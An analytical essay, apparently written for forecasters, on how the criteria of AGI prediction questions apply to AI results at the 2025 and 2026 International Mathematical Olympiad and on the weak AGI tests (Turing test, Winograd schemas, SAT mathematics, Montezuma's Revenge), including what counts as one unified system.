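They think the loop helps partly because it gives the model more room to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and it nearly always ran out on the first step. It may therefore have a workable approach to a problem but produce an incomplete proof. Each further step gives it up to another 32,768 tokens. The examiner also helps, because finding an error in a finished proof is often easier than avoiding it while writing.

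Generating more solutions doesn't seem to be enough, because MathArena's models already had 32 attempts at each problem. Huang and Yang's scaffold also worked on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after they had published their code. MathArena found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% on its own and 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have raised it from 92nd to third among 434 human participants.

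The scaffold is less tailored than o1-ioi's. Its instructions ask for IMO-level rigour but contain no theorems, and changing a few sentences could adapt them to another kind of proof. A judge who compares weights would find one system, because a single model writes, examines and corrects the proofs. So would a judge who looks at the whole system, though it includes a scaffold meant for proofs.

The most important consequence for the 2025 claims is that gold didn't require a special version of the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest, so neither could have seen the problems, and both could solve five of them with help that contained no mathematics. This makes it considerably more plausible that general improvements in long reasoning produced OpenAI's medal, as the company said. But the experiment can't rule out that any of the three public models had plenty of olympiad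 training before release.

### Released models on the 2026 problems

A year later, released models no longer needed the scaffold. The best-documented result is from Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic described on 24 July 2026, about a week after that year's IMO. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it scored 42 out of 42.

Anthropic gave the model each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. The model had no tools or scaffold and could write up to 256,000 tokens, almost eight times the reasoning limit that had constrained Gemini 2.5 Pro. One solution hit this limit, so Anthropic ran it again with the model set to think less. The model wrote four separate solutions to each of the six problems. Three other models, two of them also Anthropic's, graded all 24 against a marking scheme and accepted every one.

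Human experts then graded one solution per problem and gave each the full seven points. Anthropic had specified in advance which solutions they would see, so nobody could pick the best. This is stricter than choosing the best of 32 and makes luck an unlikely explanation. If each solution had a 90% chance of being right and the attempts were independent, all 24 would be right only about 8% of the time. The attempts aren't quite independent, since four attempts at an easy problem will tend to succeed together, but the model was clearly reliable on this exam.

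The system card also says that its tests use the final version of the model, with its safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. So the model tested on the IMO problems was apparently the same checkpoint that customers received. It couldn't have memorised the problems, because its knowledge cutoff was May 2026 and the contest took place in July.

Other released models did about as well, though the evidence is rougher. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a system from Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver. All four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), citing his LinkedIn post. Three of the four are general models, and because 42 is the maximum score, the exam could not show any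 advantage for the specialized one. According to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), the Chinese company RedNote also reported a perfect score for its own entry.

Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran a second test on eight models. Its report, *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 42 points, Claude Fable 5 41 and Kimi K3 35. All three are gold-level scores, but Kimi K3's is seven points lower than in Das's test. Different settings or graders could explain the difference. Language models graded Cline's test, and Cline warns that small changes in the prompt can shift the scores.

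Cline also made several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem, so the total can be higher than the model reached in any single attempt. If a model scores 7 and then 0 on one problem, and 0 and then 7 on another, it gets credit for 14 points, although each attempt earned only 7. This hardly affects a model that scores 42 almost every time, but it matters a lot for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller model that got 30, one point above the cutoff, for about 12 cents' worth of computation. It is uncertain whether DeepSeek V4 Flash would win gold in a single attempt.

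### What the 2026 results settle

Opus 5, a general-purpose model that people can also use for letters and spreadsheets, wrote six correct olympiad proofs. This result rules out the objections a sceptic could raise in 2025, that gold needed an unreleased model, a special version of a released one, or a scaffold written for proofs. The scores of Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol make it unlikely that the result depends on something specific to Anthropic.

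The results also weaken the suspicion that OpenAI must have built a narrow mathematics system in 2025. If several companies could put this ability into their general products a year later, it evidently doesn't require giving up other abilities. However, the results don't show how OpenAI trained the 2025 model, and a laboratory could have started with olympiad training and broadened the model afterwards.

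It is still unknown whether developers trained the 2026 models for olympiads. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data as a mixture of public internet data, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Any of these could include thousands of olympiad problems with solutions. The system card says that Anthropic did not specifically train the model for cybersecurity tasks and that its skill there probably reflects general improvement, but it makes no such statement about mathematics. This omission doesn't prove that the model was trained for olympiads, but a judge who required the developer's assurance would not have it for the IMO.

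Cline writes that DeepSeek V4 Flash isn't specially trained for olympiad problems and mistakenly cites its use through the ordinary public service as support. Using that service shows that the contest model and the product are the same, but the product itself may have had olympiad training.

Performance on other tasks is more informative. Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools on a set of research-level questions that the MathArena project drew from mathematics papers in June 2026. The model therefore probably learned more than olympiad tricks, though heavy training in mathematics as a whole would likely produce a similar result. It scored 30.2% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% but far below its own perfect score at the IMO. This unevenness is consistent with Chollet's point about trained skill.

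Human medallists also train for years on old olympiad problems, and nobody says that their medals don't count. This standard therefore seems unfair if the aim is to compare results on the exam, and there is little reason to ban practice in a question about the IMO. But people usually infer more from a student's medal than the ability to pass the exam. They expect a medallist to learn physics or accounting quickly, because they know a lot about how abilities go together in people. They know much less about how abilities go together in language models, so training on the test undermines that inference more for a model than for a student.

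Forecasters can test a released model's generality directly instead of inferring it. For example, they can give a model that won gold some accounting work to see whether it can do that too. They could not do this with the experimental models of 2025, which is probably the strongest reason for a question about generality to require a released model.

### How much the wording changes the date

Small differences in resolution criteria would have moved the date of "AI wins gold at the IMO" by a year or more.

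| What the question requires | When a judge could resolve it |
|---|---|
| Any AI system reaches a gold-medal score within the students' time limits | July 2025 |
| One language model does so, in ordinary language and without tools | July 2025 |
| A released general-purpose model reaches a gold-medal score, with any scaffold and no time limit | 2025, if the judge accepts Huang and Yang's result |
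| A released general-purpose model does so on new problems, with no scaffold or tools | July 2026 |
| The same, and its developers gave it no task-specific training | Still open, for lack of evidence |

The last condition passes Tetlock's clairvoyant test, since someone who could see every training run would know whether a model met it. But Metaculus's administrators can't see those runs, and no developer of a leading model has published enough about its data for them to decide. A question with this condition could stay open indefinitely even if a qualifying model already exists.

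A question writer could replace a condition about how the model was trained with one that outsiders can observe. One option is to require a public statement from the developer about olympiad training, which is easy to check for but depends on the developer's honesty. Another is to require the same checkpoint to pass a second test in an unrelated subject, chosen only after the model's release. The developer could still have trained the model for the IMO, but couldn't have prepared it specifically for the second test.

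## Judging mixed cases: fine-tuned copies, tools and teams of models

The version of Claude Opus 5 that customers receive solved the 2026 IMO problems without tools. Several other entries that year also started from a general model, but their developers added training, software or other models. Whether such an entry is still one general system depends on what they added.

### From a hint to a team of models

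Suppose a company wants its chatbot to do well at the next IMO. The smallest change it can make is to add a hint to the prompt. Unity doesn't change, because the same weights still solve the problems, and tailoring hardly changes if the advice is general. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* explains that the chipmaker NVIDIA's entry at IMO 2026 used prompts that told its models, for example, to prove smaller results first or to search for counterexamples. Any teacher might give a student the same advice. But if an engineer reads Problem 3 and then adds "reflect the point in the line AB", the engineer has solved part of the problem.

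The company could also add olympiad problems to the chatbot's training data. The chatbot would still have only one set of weights, so its unity would be unaffected. But it would be more tailored, and outsiders usually can't tell by how much. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out that the training behind the gold-level systems of 2025 remains largely undisclosed.

Alternatively, the company could use the same problems to fine-tune a separate copy. This might involve no more tailoring, but there are now two checkpoints, and the company can't credit a single system with both the copy's medal and the original's skill at tax forms. The copy may well have kept its other abilities, but the company would have to test it to show that it can do both.

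A general tool such as Python, which lets the chatbot write and run programs, hardly affects unity, because the weights and the tool both stay the same from one task to the next. Python also adds much less tailoring than olympiad training does, because it is just as useful for household budgets. An IMO question might still ban it, since students may not use computers, but that rule is about fairness rather than generality. Allowing Python does leave a loophole, because the chatbot could use a published package that contains a ready-made geometry solver. A solver that the chatbot writes during the exam is much less of a problem, because it is the chatbot's own work.

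A specialized solver adds far more tailoring, because people built it for the kind of task in the test. It can also weaken unity. If a chatbot sends a geometry problem to AlphaGeometry and copies out the proof, a second trained network has done the work, and the chatbot has done little more than the people who sent geometry problems to AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024. A judge can measure how much the solver matters by repeating the exam without it. If the score drops from 42 to 28, 14 points depended on the solver.

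The most complicated arrangement is a team of different checkpoints. The team is least like a single model if each checkpoint handles its own kind of problem, and more like one if they all work on every problem. How tailored the team is depends on how the developers trained each checkpoint. A team of identical copies raises neither concern, because it is one model running several times.

### One network or several models

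A mixture-of-experts model is one trained network, though its name suggests a team. Many of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. RedNote's dots3-note Preview has 256 experts in each of 45 layers. Each of these layers uses eight of them for each token, plus one that processes every token, according to dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*. The model has 280 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token, which saves a lot of computation.

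Developers normally train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model together and don't assign them subjects such as geometry or algebra. The router chooses experts again at every layer and for every token, so even a short proof passes through a great many combinations. No expert could answer a question alone, so a judge should count the whole network as one model.

GPT-5 also has a router, but it chooses between two separate models, one fast and one slower. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the combination "a unified system". Smaller versions of both models take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to combine the models' abilities in a single model, so it evidently didn't consider GPT-5 a single model yet.

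GPT-5 would probably still be "unified" in Metaculus's sense, because its models differ in how long they reason, not in which tests they can take. But a judge who requires one checkpoint has to know which model answered. Testers can ensure this by calling the reasoning model directly through OpenAI's API. Otherwise, repeating the same test could involve a different model, because OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models.

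When automatic safety checks block a request to Claude Fable 5 that seems risky, for instance in biology or cybersecurity, an Opus model can answer it instead. Anthropic labels such replies with the name of the model that wrote them, but in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Fable 5 a score of 60 on a general index "with fallback", so the score may include answers from Opus.

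This can change whether a system passes. Suppose Fable answers 88 of an exam's 100 questions and gets 82 right, and Opus answers the 12 that the checks block and gets 10 right. If the pass mark is 90, the product passes with 92, but Fable alone fails with 82. An olympiad paper is unlikely to trigger the checks, but a broad exam with a biology section could.

Two products can also share one model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. A judge could therefore combine a biology result from Mythos with a mathematics result from Fable if the test is whether the weights match, but not if each product counts separately.

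### NVIDIA's three checkpoints at IMO 2026

NVIDIA's entry is an unusually well-documented team of models, because the company published its checkpoints, training data, code and proofs. NVIDIA trained two specialized copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a released model that is itself a mixture of experts.

One copy learned from about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and correcting proofs for 15,818 difficult problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's general model, wrote the initial proofs. More than half of the examples taught the copy to check proofs. The other copy was trained with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. NVIDIA chose problems that the released model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, to avoid any that were too easy or too hard.

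At the contest, the released model and the two copies worked on each problem as follows:

1. Each checkpoint wrote 128 proofs, 16 for each of eight different prompts, which made 384 in total.
2. The two specialized copies judged every proof eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts called it complete and correct.
3. If the system accepted none, it selected up to 16 of the best proofs, and the three checkpoints used the criticisms to write 192 new versions. The search could last up to eight rounds.
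4. All three checkpoints then graded the finalists from 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

NVIDIA's system had no internet access, formal prover or other tool. Official IMO graders gave it 30 points, one more than the gold cutoff. It earned 28 points for four complete solutions and one point of partial credit on each of the other two problems, and it needed only one of those two points for gold. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 points in 2024, one point short of that year's cutoff, which was also 29.

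This entry would qualify under a question that banned tools but allowed any training, even though NVIDIA had tailored it heavily. The case for counting it as one system is stronger than it was for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, because all three of NVIDIA's checkpoints attempted every problem. But the checkpoints are still three sets of weights, and only one is the general model NVIDIA started from.

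NVIDIA also tested each checkpoint alone on 30 practice problems, worth 210 points, and had three other companies' models grade the results. In the first two columns of scores, a proof earns points only if the system accepted it. The last column also includes the best remaining proof for each unsolved problem.

| Which checkpoints wrote and checked the proofs | After one round | After eight rounds | With the best remaining proofs |
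|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Copy trained on examples | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Copy trained by reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three | 91 | 167 | 188 |

The copy trained on examples had twice as many points as the released model after one round, but only two points more after eight rounds. For that copy, fine-tuning seems to have saved time more than it added ability. Combining the copies had a clearer benefit. In the first round, a version of the system accepted proofs for 18 problems from the two specialized copies, and 12 of those problems were solved by one copy but not the other. When the copy trained by reinforcement learning made twice as many attempts, it solved just one of the five problems that only the other copy had solved.

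It is doubtful that the released model would have won gold alone. If the score fell by the same proportion as on the practice problems, 30 points would become about 26. This estimate may be too low, because the team made three times as many first attempts and NVIDIA deliberately included some practice problems that the released model had failed in an earlier run. But the team had only one point to spare, so even a small drop could have meant missing gold.

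### Two perfect scores with less documentation

Huawei and RedNote each scored 42 at the same contest but published much less about how their systems worked. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. Such a rule prevents people from dividing up the problems by hand, but software can still do so.

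Huawei's entry was called Celia, after the assistant on its phones. ITBear's *华为小艺斩获IMO2026满分金牌 彰显AI在复杂数学求解领域新突破* (2026) describes how the ordinary assistant works out what a user wants, finds a suitable service in a library of "skills", and runs it. This is a little like the app with thirty buttons, except that software chooses the button. ITBear's account of Huawei's announcement credits the result to progress in long reasoning, coordination of tools and strict checking, but doesn't name any tools or training data.

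*华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes the entrant more specifically as an agent that Huawei optimised for contests, not a general large model. The agent reportedly translates problems into a formal representation and can use programs for symbolic computation and geometric drawing. It isn't clear whether Huawei supplied this description. If the description is right, the entry is heavily tailored, and its medal is weak evidence about the assistant on people's phones.

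IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the perfect score in a statement in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). As with Google in 2025, his statement is good evidence that the proofs are correct, but not that one model wrote them.

Celia also scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory exam of the 2026 International Physics Olympiad, according to 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), a promotional article. The exam included diagrams and graphs, so the result is some evidence of breadth. But the article doesn't show that the same version took both exams. It attributes part of the success to precise symbolic computation. It also says the technology will reach the Celia app gradually, so the version that took the physics exam was evidently not the one customers had.

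RedNote's case is easier to misjudge because the company released a model with a similar name a few weeks later. Chen identified the entrant as dots-note-3.0, then in beta. On 14 August, RedNote's laboratory, dots studio, released dots3-note Preview, and some coverage credited that model with the perfect score. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) corrects this. The laboratory said it had used a branch of the model inside an internal scaffold that wrote proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them.

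A branch is a version developed separately from the released model, so it is probably a different checkpoint. The laboratory may have trained it on thousands of proofs or changed very little. Its tools may have been as general as Python or as specialized as a geometry solver. Without those details, the released model's ability to write code and interpret images doesn't show that the contest version could do the same.

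There is better evidence that the system was a single model. 凤凰网's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026) reports that one model both wrote and evaluated the proofs. This fits the laboratory's training method, which splits a task that may last tens of hours into stages. After each stage, the same weights estimate how well the rest of the task will go, so training doesn't have to wait for the final result.

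NVIDIA trained its copies on thousands of problems similar to the IMO's, although the same article argues that nobody could train specifically for the IMO because its problems are secret.

### Gato, one network trained on everything it does

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, is almost the opposite of NVIDIA's team. It is a single network of about 1.2 billion weights that plays Atari games, captions images, holds simple conversations and stacks blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on recorded examples of 604 control tasks, together with text and images. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of those tasks.

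Gato is clearly a single model and not a bundle, since the same weights perform every task. But it was trained on nearly all the tasks it can do. To get it to do tasks they had left out of its training, the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of those tasks. For one of these, a boxing game, fine-tuning Gato worked no better than training a new network from scratch.

Gato's 604 tasks are a lot, but adding another skill took new data and more training by its developers. This is a weakness in the argument that a system with enough skills would be general for most purposes, however it acquired them. Drexler's argument about collections of services is similar and has the same weakness.

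### Three readings of "one general system"

Judges could reasonably read the phrase in at least three ways:

- Under a strict reading, one set of weights does everything, with general tools at most and no task-specific training.
- Under a middle reading, one set of weights takes every test with general tools at most. Its developers may have trained it for the tests, but the same version must also do unrelated tasks that they didn't choose.
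- Under a lenient reading, any combination of models and tools counts if it does many kinds of task and nobody has to assign the tasks by hand.

| Case | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without tools | Unknown, because its training data is undisclosed | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 behind its router | No | No, unless one model answers everything | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 with fallback | No, if Opus answers anything | Only for Fable's own answers | Yes |
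| NVIDIA's three checkpoints | No | No | Arguably, since one of them is a general model |
| Huawei's contest agent | No, if reports of contest tuning are right | Unknown | Probably, once it is part of the Celia assistant |
| RedNote's branch | Unknown | Unknown, because its tools and other abilities are undisclosed | Probably |
| Gato | No | No, because it needs training for new tasks | Yes |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | No | No | No, because people divided up the problems |

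Nothing in the table clearly passes the strict reading, partly because outsiders can't check whether a system complies with its ban on task-specific training. The lenient reading is too easy to meet, since Gato meets it and few people would call Gato a general AI. The middle reading is probably best for most questions about generality, because it separates the cases mostly by things outsiders can test.

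### A redrafted clause

A question writer who wants the middle reading could replace "a single unified software system" with these rules:

1. One AI system must meet every criterion. "One AI system" means a single checkpoint together with its scaffold and tools. Every test must start from that checkpoint, and no other model may write, correct or select its answers. A mixture-of-experts network is one checkpoint. If a router or fallback obtains an answer from a different model, that answer counts as wrong.
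2. The developer may have trained the checkpoint on anything except the test questions. The system may update its own weights during a test, but people may not choose data for it or give it hints once they have seen the questions.
3. The system may use general tools, such as Python with its standard library, and any program that it writes during the test. It may not use software that people built for the kind of task in the test.
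4. After the developer has fixed the version, a grader named in the question draws three tests at random from a published list of twenty in unrelated subjects. The same checkpoint, scaffold and tools must do at least as well as the median adult on each.
5. Within 90 days of the result, the developer or an independent tester must identify the checkpoint, scaffold and tools and give the grader access. Otherwise the result doesn't count and the question stays open. If no result has qualified by the closing date, the question resolves as no.

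The unit being judged is a checkpoint and its equipment, not a product, because a company can change the models behind a product without changing the product's name. Systems may update their weights during a test because some tests require learning. Otherwise, a program couldn't learn *Montezuma's Revenge* by reinforcement learning. The clause also applies regardless of what was in the training data, so a developer gains nothing by withholding that information.

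Applying the clause to the table gives nearly the same results as the middle reading. Opus 5 would qualify if it passed the three extra tests. GPT-5 and Fable 5 could qualify on the answers of one named model. NVIDIA's team of models would fail, but the company could enter one of its specialized copies alone. A copy that won gold and still did well in unrelated subjects should count. Gato would almost certainly fail the extra tests.

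The entries from Huawei and RedNote wouldn't count unless the companies disclosed more. This could be unfair to RedNote in particular, whose branch may well be a general model. But the disclosure requirement would have made little difference to forecasters. Huawei's score became public on 21 July 2026 and Anthropic described Opus 5 on 24 July, so the requirement would have delayed the resolution of a question about gold at the IMO by about three days, provided that Opus 5 passed the extra tests. It would be a much bigger problem for forecasters if only one secretive company could meet the criteria.

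Some decisions would still need judgment. A computer algebra program is a general tool for engineers, but it can also solve certain olympiad problems almost unaided. The clause allows Python's standard library and excludes the algebra program, but a company could argue that all its customers get the same program and that nobody built it for contests.

It is also debatable which tasks count as "unrelated". In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 used the same workflow to earn full marks on the 2026 olympiads in mathematics, physics and informatics and come close to GPT-5.6 in chemistry. That is more breadth than Gemini or OpenAI's model had publicly demonstrated in July 2025. But all four are school contests in technical subjects, and a company that prepares for one might easily prepare for the others. A list of tasks that included bookkeeping, letter writing and holiday planning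 would be a better test, although graders would find it harder to agree on scores.

The requirement to keep the same scaffold could cause the most disputes. Scaffolds can greatly affect scores. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points on the IMO 2026 problems with one scaffold and 32.0 with another. If developers could replace the scaffold for each test, they could put most of the tailoring there. But a scaffold like Huang and Yang's, which asks for a rigorous proof and then looks for gaps in it, would work very badly for planning a holiday. The grader would have to decide whether rewriting three sentences of the scaffold's instructions adjusts it or creates a new one.

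## Has one system met the weak AGI tests?

The weak AGI question contains none of these rules, so whoever resolves it has to apply the original wording, which requires one "unified" software system to pass a Turing test, a set of Winograd schemas, the mathematics section of the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question appears to still be open in December 2026, and neither Metaculus nor the question's author seems to have published a ruling on any model.

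GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, may well be able to pass all four weak AGI tests. But there seems to be no public demonstration of a single version of it, or of any other model, passing them all.

### How the forecast has moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community median, which is the date that they collectively think the event is as likely to come before as after. In October 2022 the median was in 2028. It was once as early as 18 October 2025, according to a Manifold user who opened a market on the question at the time. Metaculus has since shown these figures:

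| Date of the forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| Between 26 July and 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

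The last forecast may be older than Astra, so the drop of almost ten months since June isn't evidence of how forecasters reacted to that model.

The median moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, even though AI models were improving quickly. Arithmetic could explain much of this shift. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026. Once that day passed without a qualifying system, they had to spread the full 100% over later dates. That alone would move the median to the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5%, which is 25% plus half of the remaining 75%.

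The old forecast reached 50% in April 2027 and 75% in June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, it reached 62.5% in November 2028. More of the probability was probably near the start, which would move that date to perhaps mid-2028. The community's actual median in February 2026 was February 2028. So a forecaster who had learned only that the question was still open could reasonably have moved their median about as far as the community did, or further.

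There is little documentation of any other reason. Users can vote on "key factors" on Anthony's question page, but in October 2025 the top two were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median for the strong AGI question moved slightly earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. Forecasters therefore don't seem to have become more pessimistic about AI in general. The passage of time affects this median less than the weak question's, because forecasters had given little probability to 2025 and 2026. Some may also have decided that nobody would bother to run the weak question's old tests, or that the video game was harder than they had thought, but these are guesses.

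By the time of the latest forecast, the strong question's median had moved to November 2030, so Metaculus forecasters had brought both dates forward.

### The Turing test

The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

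Both models had instructions to pose as a shy young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. Without that persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. Using a persona doesn't stop GPT-4.5 from counting as a single system, because the weights stay the same, and the weak AGI question doesn't ban it. But the persona may have led judges to excuse GPT-4.5's weaker answers, much as the desert island did for the 1998 Loebner winner.

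As in the Loebner Silver rules, the study's conversations were in writing, and judges compared the program directly with a person. However, the judges had five minutes, while the Loebner contest in its later years allowed about 25. Jones and Bergen's judges were students and paid online participants, and judges with experience of chatbots might ask better questions. The contest no longer runs, so a resolver has to decide whether a different test is similar enough. A strict resolver would probably consider five minutes too short, particularly as the question requires a system to pass "reliably".

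The Turing test result also comes from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI removed from its API in 2025. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with proposed tests of general intelligence, gives no Turing test result for Astra and lists only "Prior GPT evidence".

A newer model wouldn't necessarily do as well, because capability alone doesn't make a program seem human. Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4o, without a persona, convinced judges it was human only 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a far less capable program from the 1960s. Astra would probably do well with a good persona, but this still needs to be tested.

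### Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics

For Winograd schemas, the published scores don't clearly support the common claim that AI passed these two tests years ago. Google's ST-MoE scored 96.1% on WinoGrande in 2022, but it was a language model fine-tuned on that test's training examples. General-purpose models without such fine-tuning fell just short of the 90% pass mark. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic reported 88.5% for Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The leading developers have mostly stopped reporting WinoGrande scores since then, presumably because they find harder tests more informative.

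A later model could very likely gain the missing two points. The question also allows fine-tuning and comparable sets of schemas. But ST-MoE's score can't count for Astra, and a resolver who wants a published score from the same model that passes the other tests may not find one. Running WinoGrande on a current model would be cheap and easy, so the missing score reflects a lack of interest in the test more than a limit on what models can do.

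The SAT has a similar problem. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, comfortably above the pass mark. But OpenAI gave it the questions as text, with an image only where a question needed one, while the weak AGI question requires the system to work from images of the exam pages.

There is strong indirect evidence that Astra could read a page of school algebra and solve it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also describes Astra operating a computer from what appears on the screen, for example to fill in a US tax form. A lenient resolver could accept this evidence, but a strict one would require a direct test with a photographed SAT paper.

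### Programs built for *Montezuma's Revenge*

Purpose-built programs were exploring the temple in Montezuma's Revenge before the weak AGI question opened. In 2018, OpenAI researchers gave a program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. To measure familiarity, they trained one neural network to predict the output of another whose weights were random and fixed. Predictions improved for screens the program saw often, so a large error meant the screen was new. The program typically found 20 or more of the 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them.

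Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber announced the same year, solved the problem differently. It works as follows:

1. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, storing each as a very small, blurry image of the screen.
2. It chooses one of them, usually one it has seldom visited.
3. It returns there by restoring a saved state of the game, without having to play its way back.
4. It makes random moves from that point and adds any new situations to the archive.

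Once this search finds a good route, a second stage trains a neural network to follow it from the start, even when small random delays disrupt the timing. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without any game-specific knowledge, against about 4,750 for the human player researchers commonly use for comparison. When given some game-specific information, such as which room the explorer was in, it averaged more than 650,000.

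Agent57, which DeepMind announced in March 2020, was the first program to beat the human score on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. It averaged about 9,350 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But DeepMind trained a separate set of weights for each game, so the version that played *Montezuma's Revenge* couldn't play the other 56 games or take the SAT.

None of these programs could resolve the question, since none could hold a conversation or do mathematics. Connecting one to a chatbot would produce the kind of cobbled-together system that the definition of "unified" excludes. They also needed far more practice than the question's limit allows. Go-Explore's search used around a billion frames, or more than 4,000 hours of play. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play, to pass the human score in every game. DeepMind later reduced this to 390 million frames,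 but that is still about 1,800 hours, or 18 times the limit.

A high score wouldn't be enough either, because the question requires the system to explore all 24 rooms, and a program can earn more points by clearing the same parts of the temple repeatedly.

### From Operator to Astra

Language models, by contrast, have learned what keys, ladders and skulls are before they start the game, but early ones were very poor at interpreting the screen and controlling the character.

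*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an informal test of Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use a web browser. The writer made a simplified platform game meant to be about as complex as the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a grappling tool. But it got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was slowly climbing, and it finished only after the writer told it to keep pressing "up".

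The writer concluded that the game test was already satisfied "per its original intention", although the real game's visuals and controls seemed far beyond Operator. That conclusion is too generous because the question requires the system to play from visual inputs, so poor vision is a reason to fail it. A resolver would also have to consider whether hints from a person during play count as help the system isn't supposed to receive.

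In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug published a video of Astra playing through level 3 of the real game. He doubted that the run met the detailed criteria, because the model often paused to reason.

The pauses probably don't disqualify Astra, since the question requires only the "equivalent" of real-time play. If Astra thinks for 20 seconds before each half-second of play, one hour of play requires 7,200 decisions and 40 hours of thinking. That hour would use one of the 100 hours allowed if the limit covers only play, or 41 if it also covers thinking.

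The question doesn't mention reaction speed, and a rule against pausing the game would mostly test how quickly a company's computers can run the model. There is still a case for counting the pauses against the system, because they make the game much easier, and a person has to jump over a rolling skull without stopping to think.

The other requirements could cause more trouble:

- **Rooms.** Finishing a level doesn't prove that the player has explored it all. TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge*, which describes the Commodore 64 version, explains that the player works down through each pyramid to a treasure room at the bottom. The Atari levels also end at the treasure, so a player who takes a direct route can miss rooms on the way. Three levels offer more chances to see every room, but a resolver would need a list of the rooms Astra entered.
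- **Hours.** A successful run probably takes only a small part of the 100 hours. But earlier attempts count too if the model learned anything from them, and a video of one run can't show how many there were.
- **Inputs and controls.** The run wouldn't count if the software gave the model the explorer's coordinates from the game's memory. Key presses that stand in for the joystick should be fine.
- **Scaffold.** Notes that the model writes for itself are much less of a problem than a map or a list of instructions that a person wrote for this game. The question doesn't clearly ban either, but a program that plans the route or times the jumps would be a specialized part.

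The run is strong evidence that Astra can play the game well, but it remains weak evidence that Astra has met the criteria until somebody publishes a full log with these details.

### Does playing from prior knowledge count as learning?

The question requires a system to be able to "learn" the game. Astra had almost certainly read about *Montezuma's Revenge* during training, and may have read complete guides to its rooms. If it played well from its first attempt, a sceptic could say that it hadn't learned the game within the 100 hours.

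The literal wording favours Astra, since a system that needs no practice has used less than 100 hours. People also bring knowledge to the game, and nobody would disqualify a student for having read a guide. But a system that relies on memorised guides would avoid the learning that the hours limit is meant to test.

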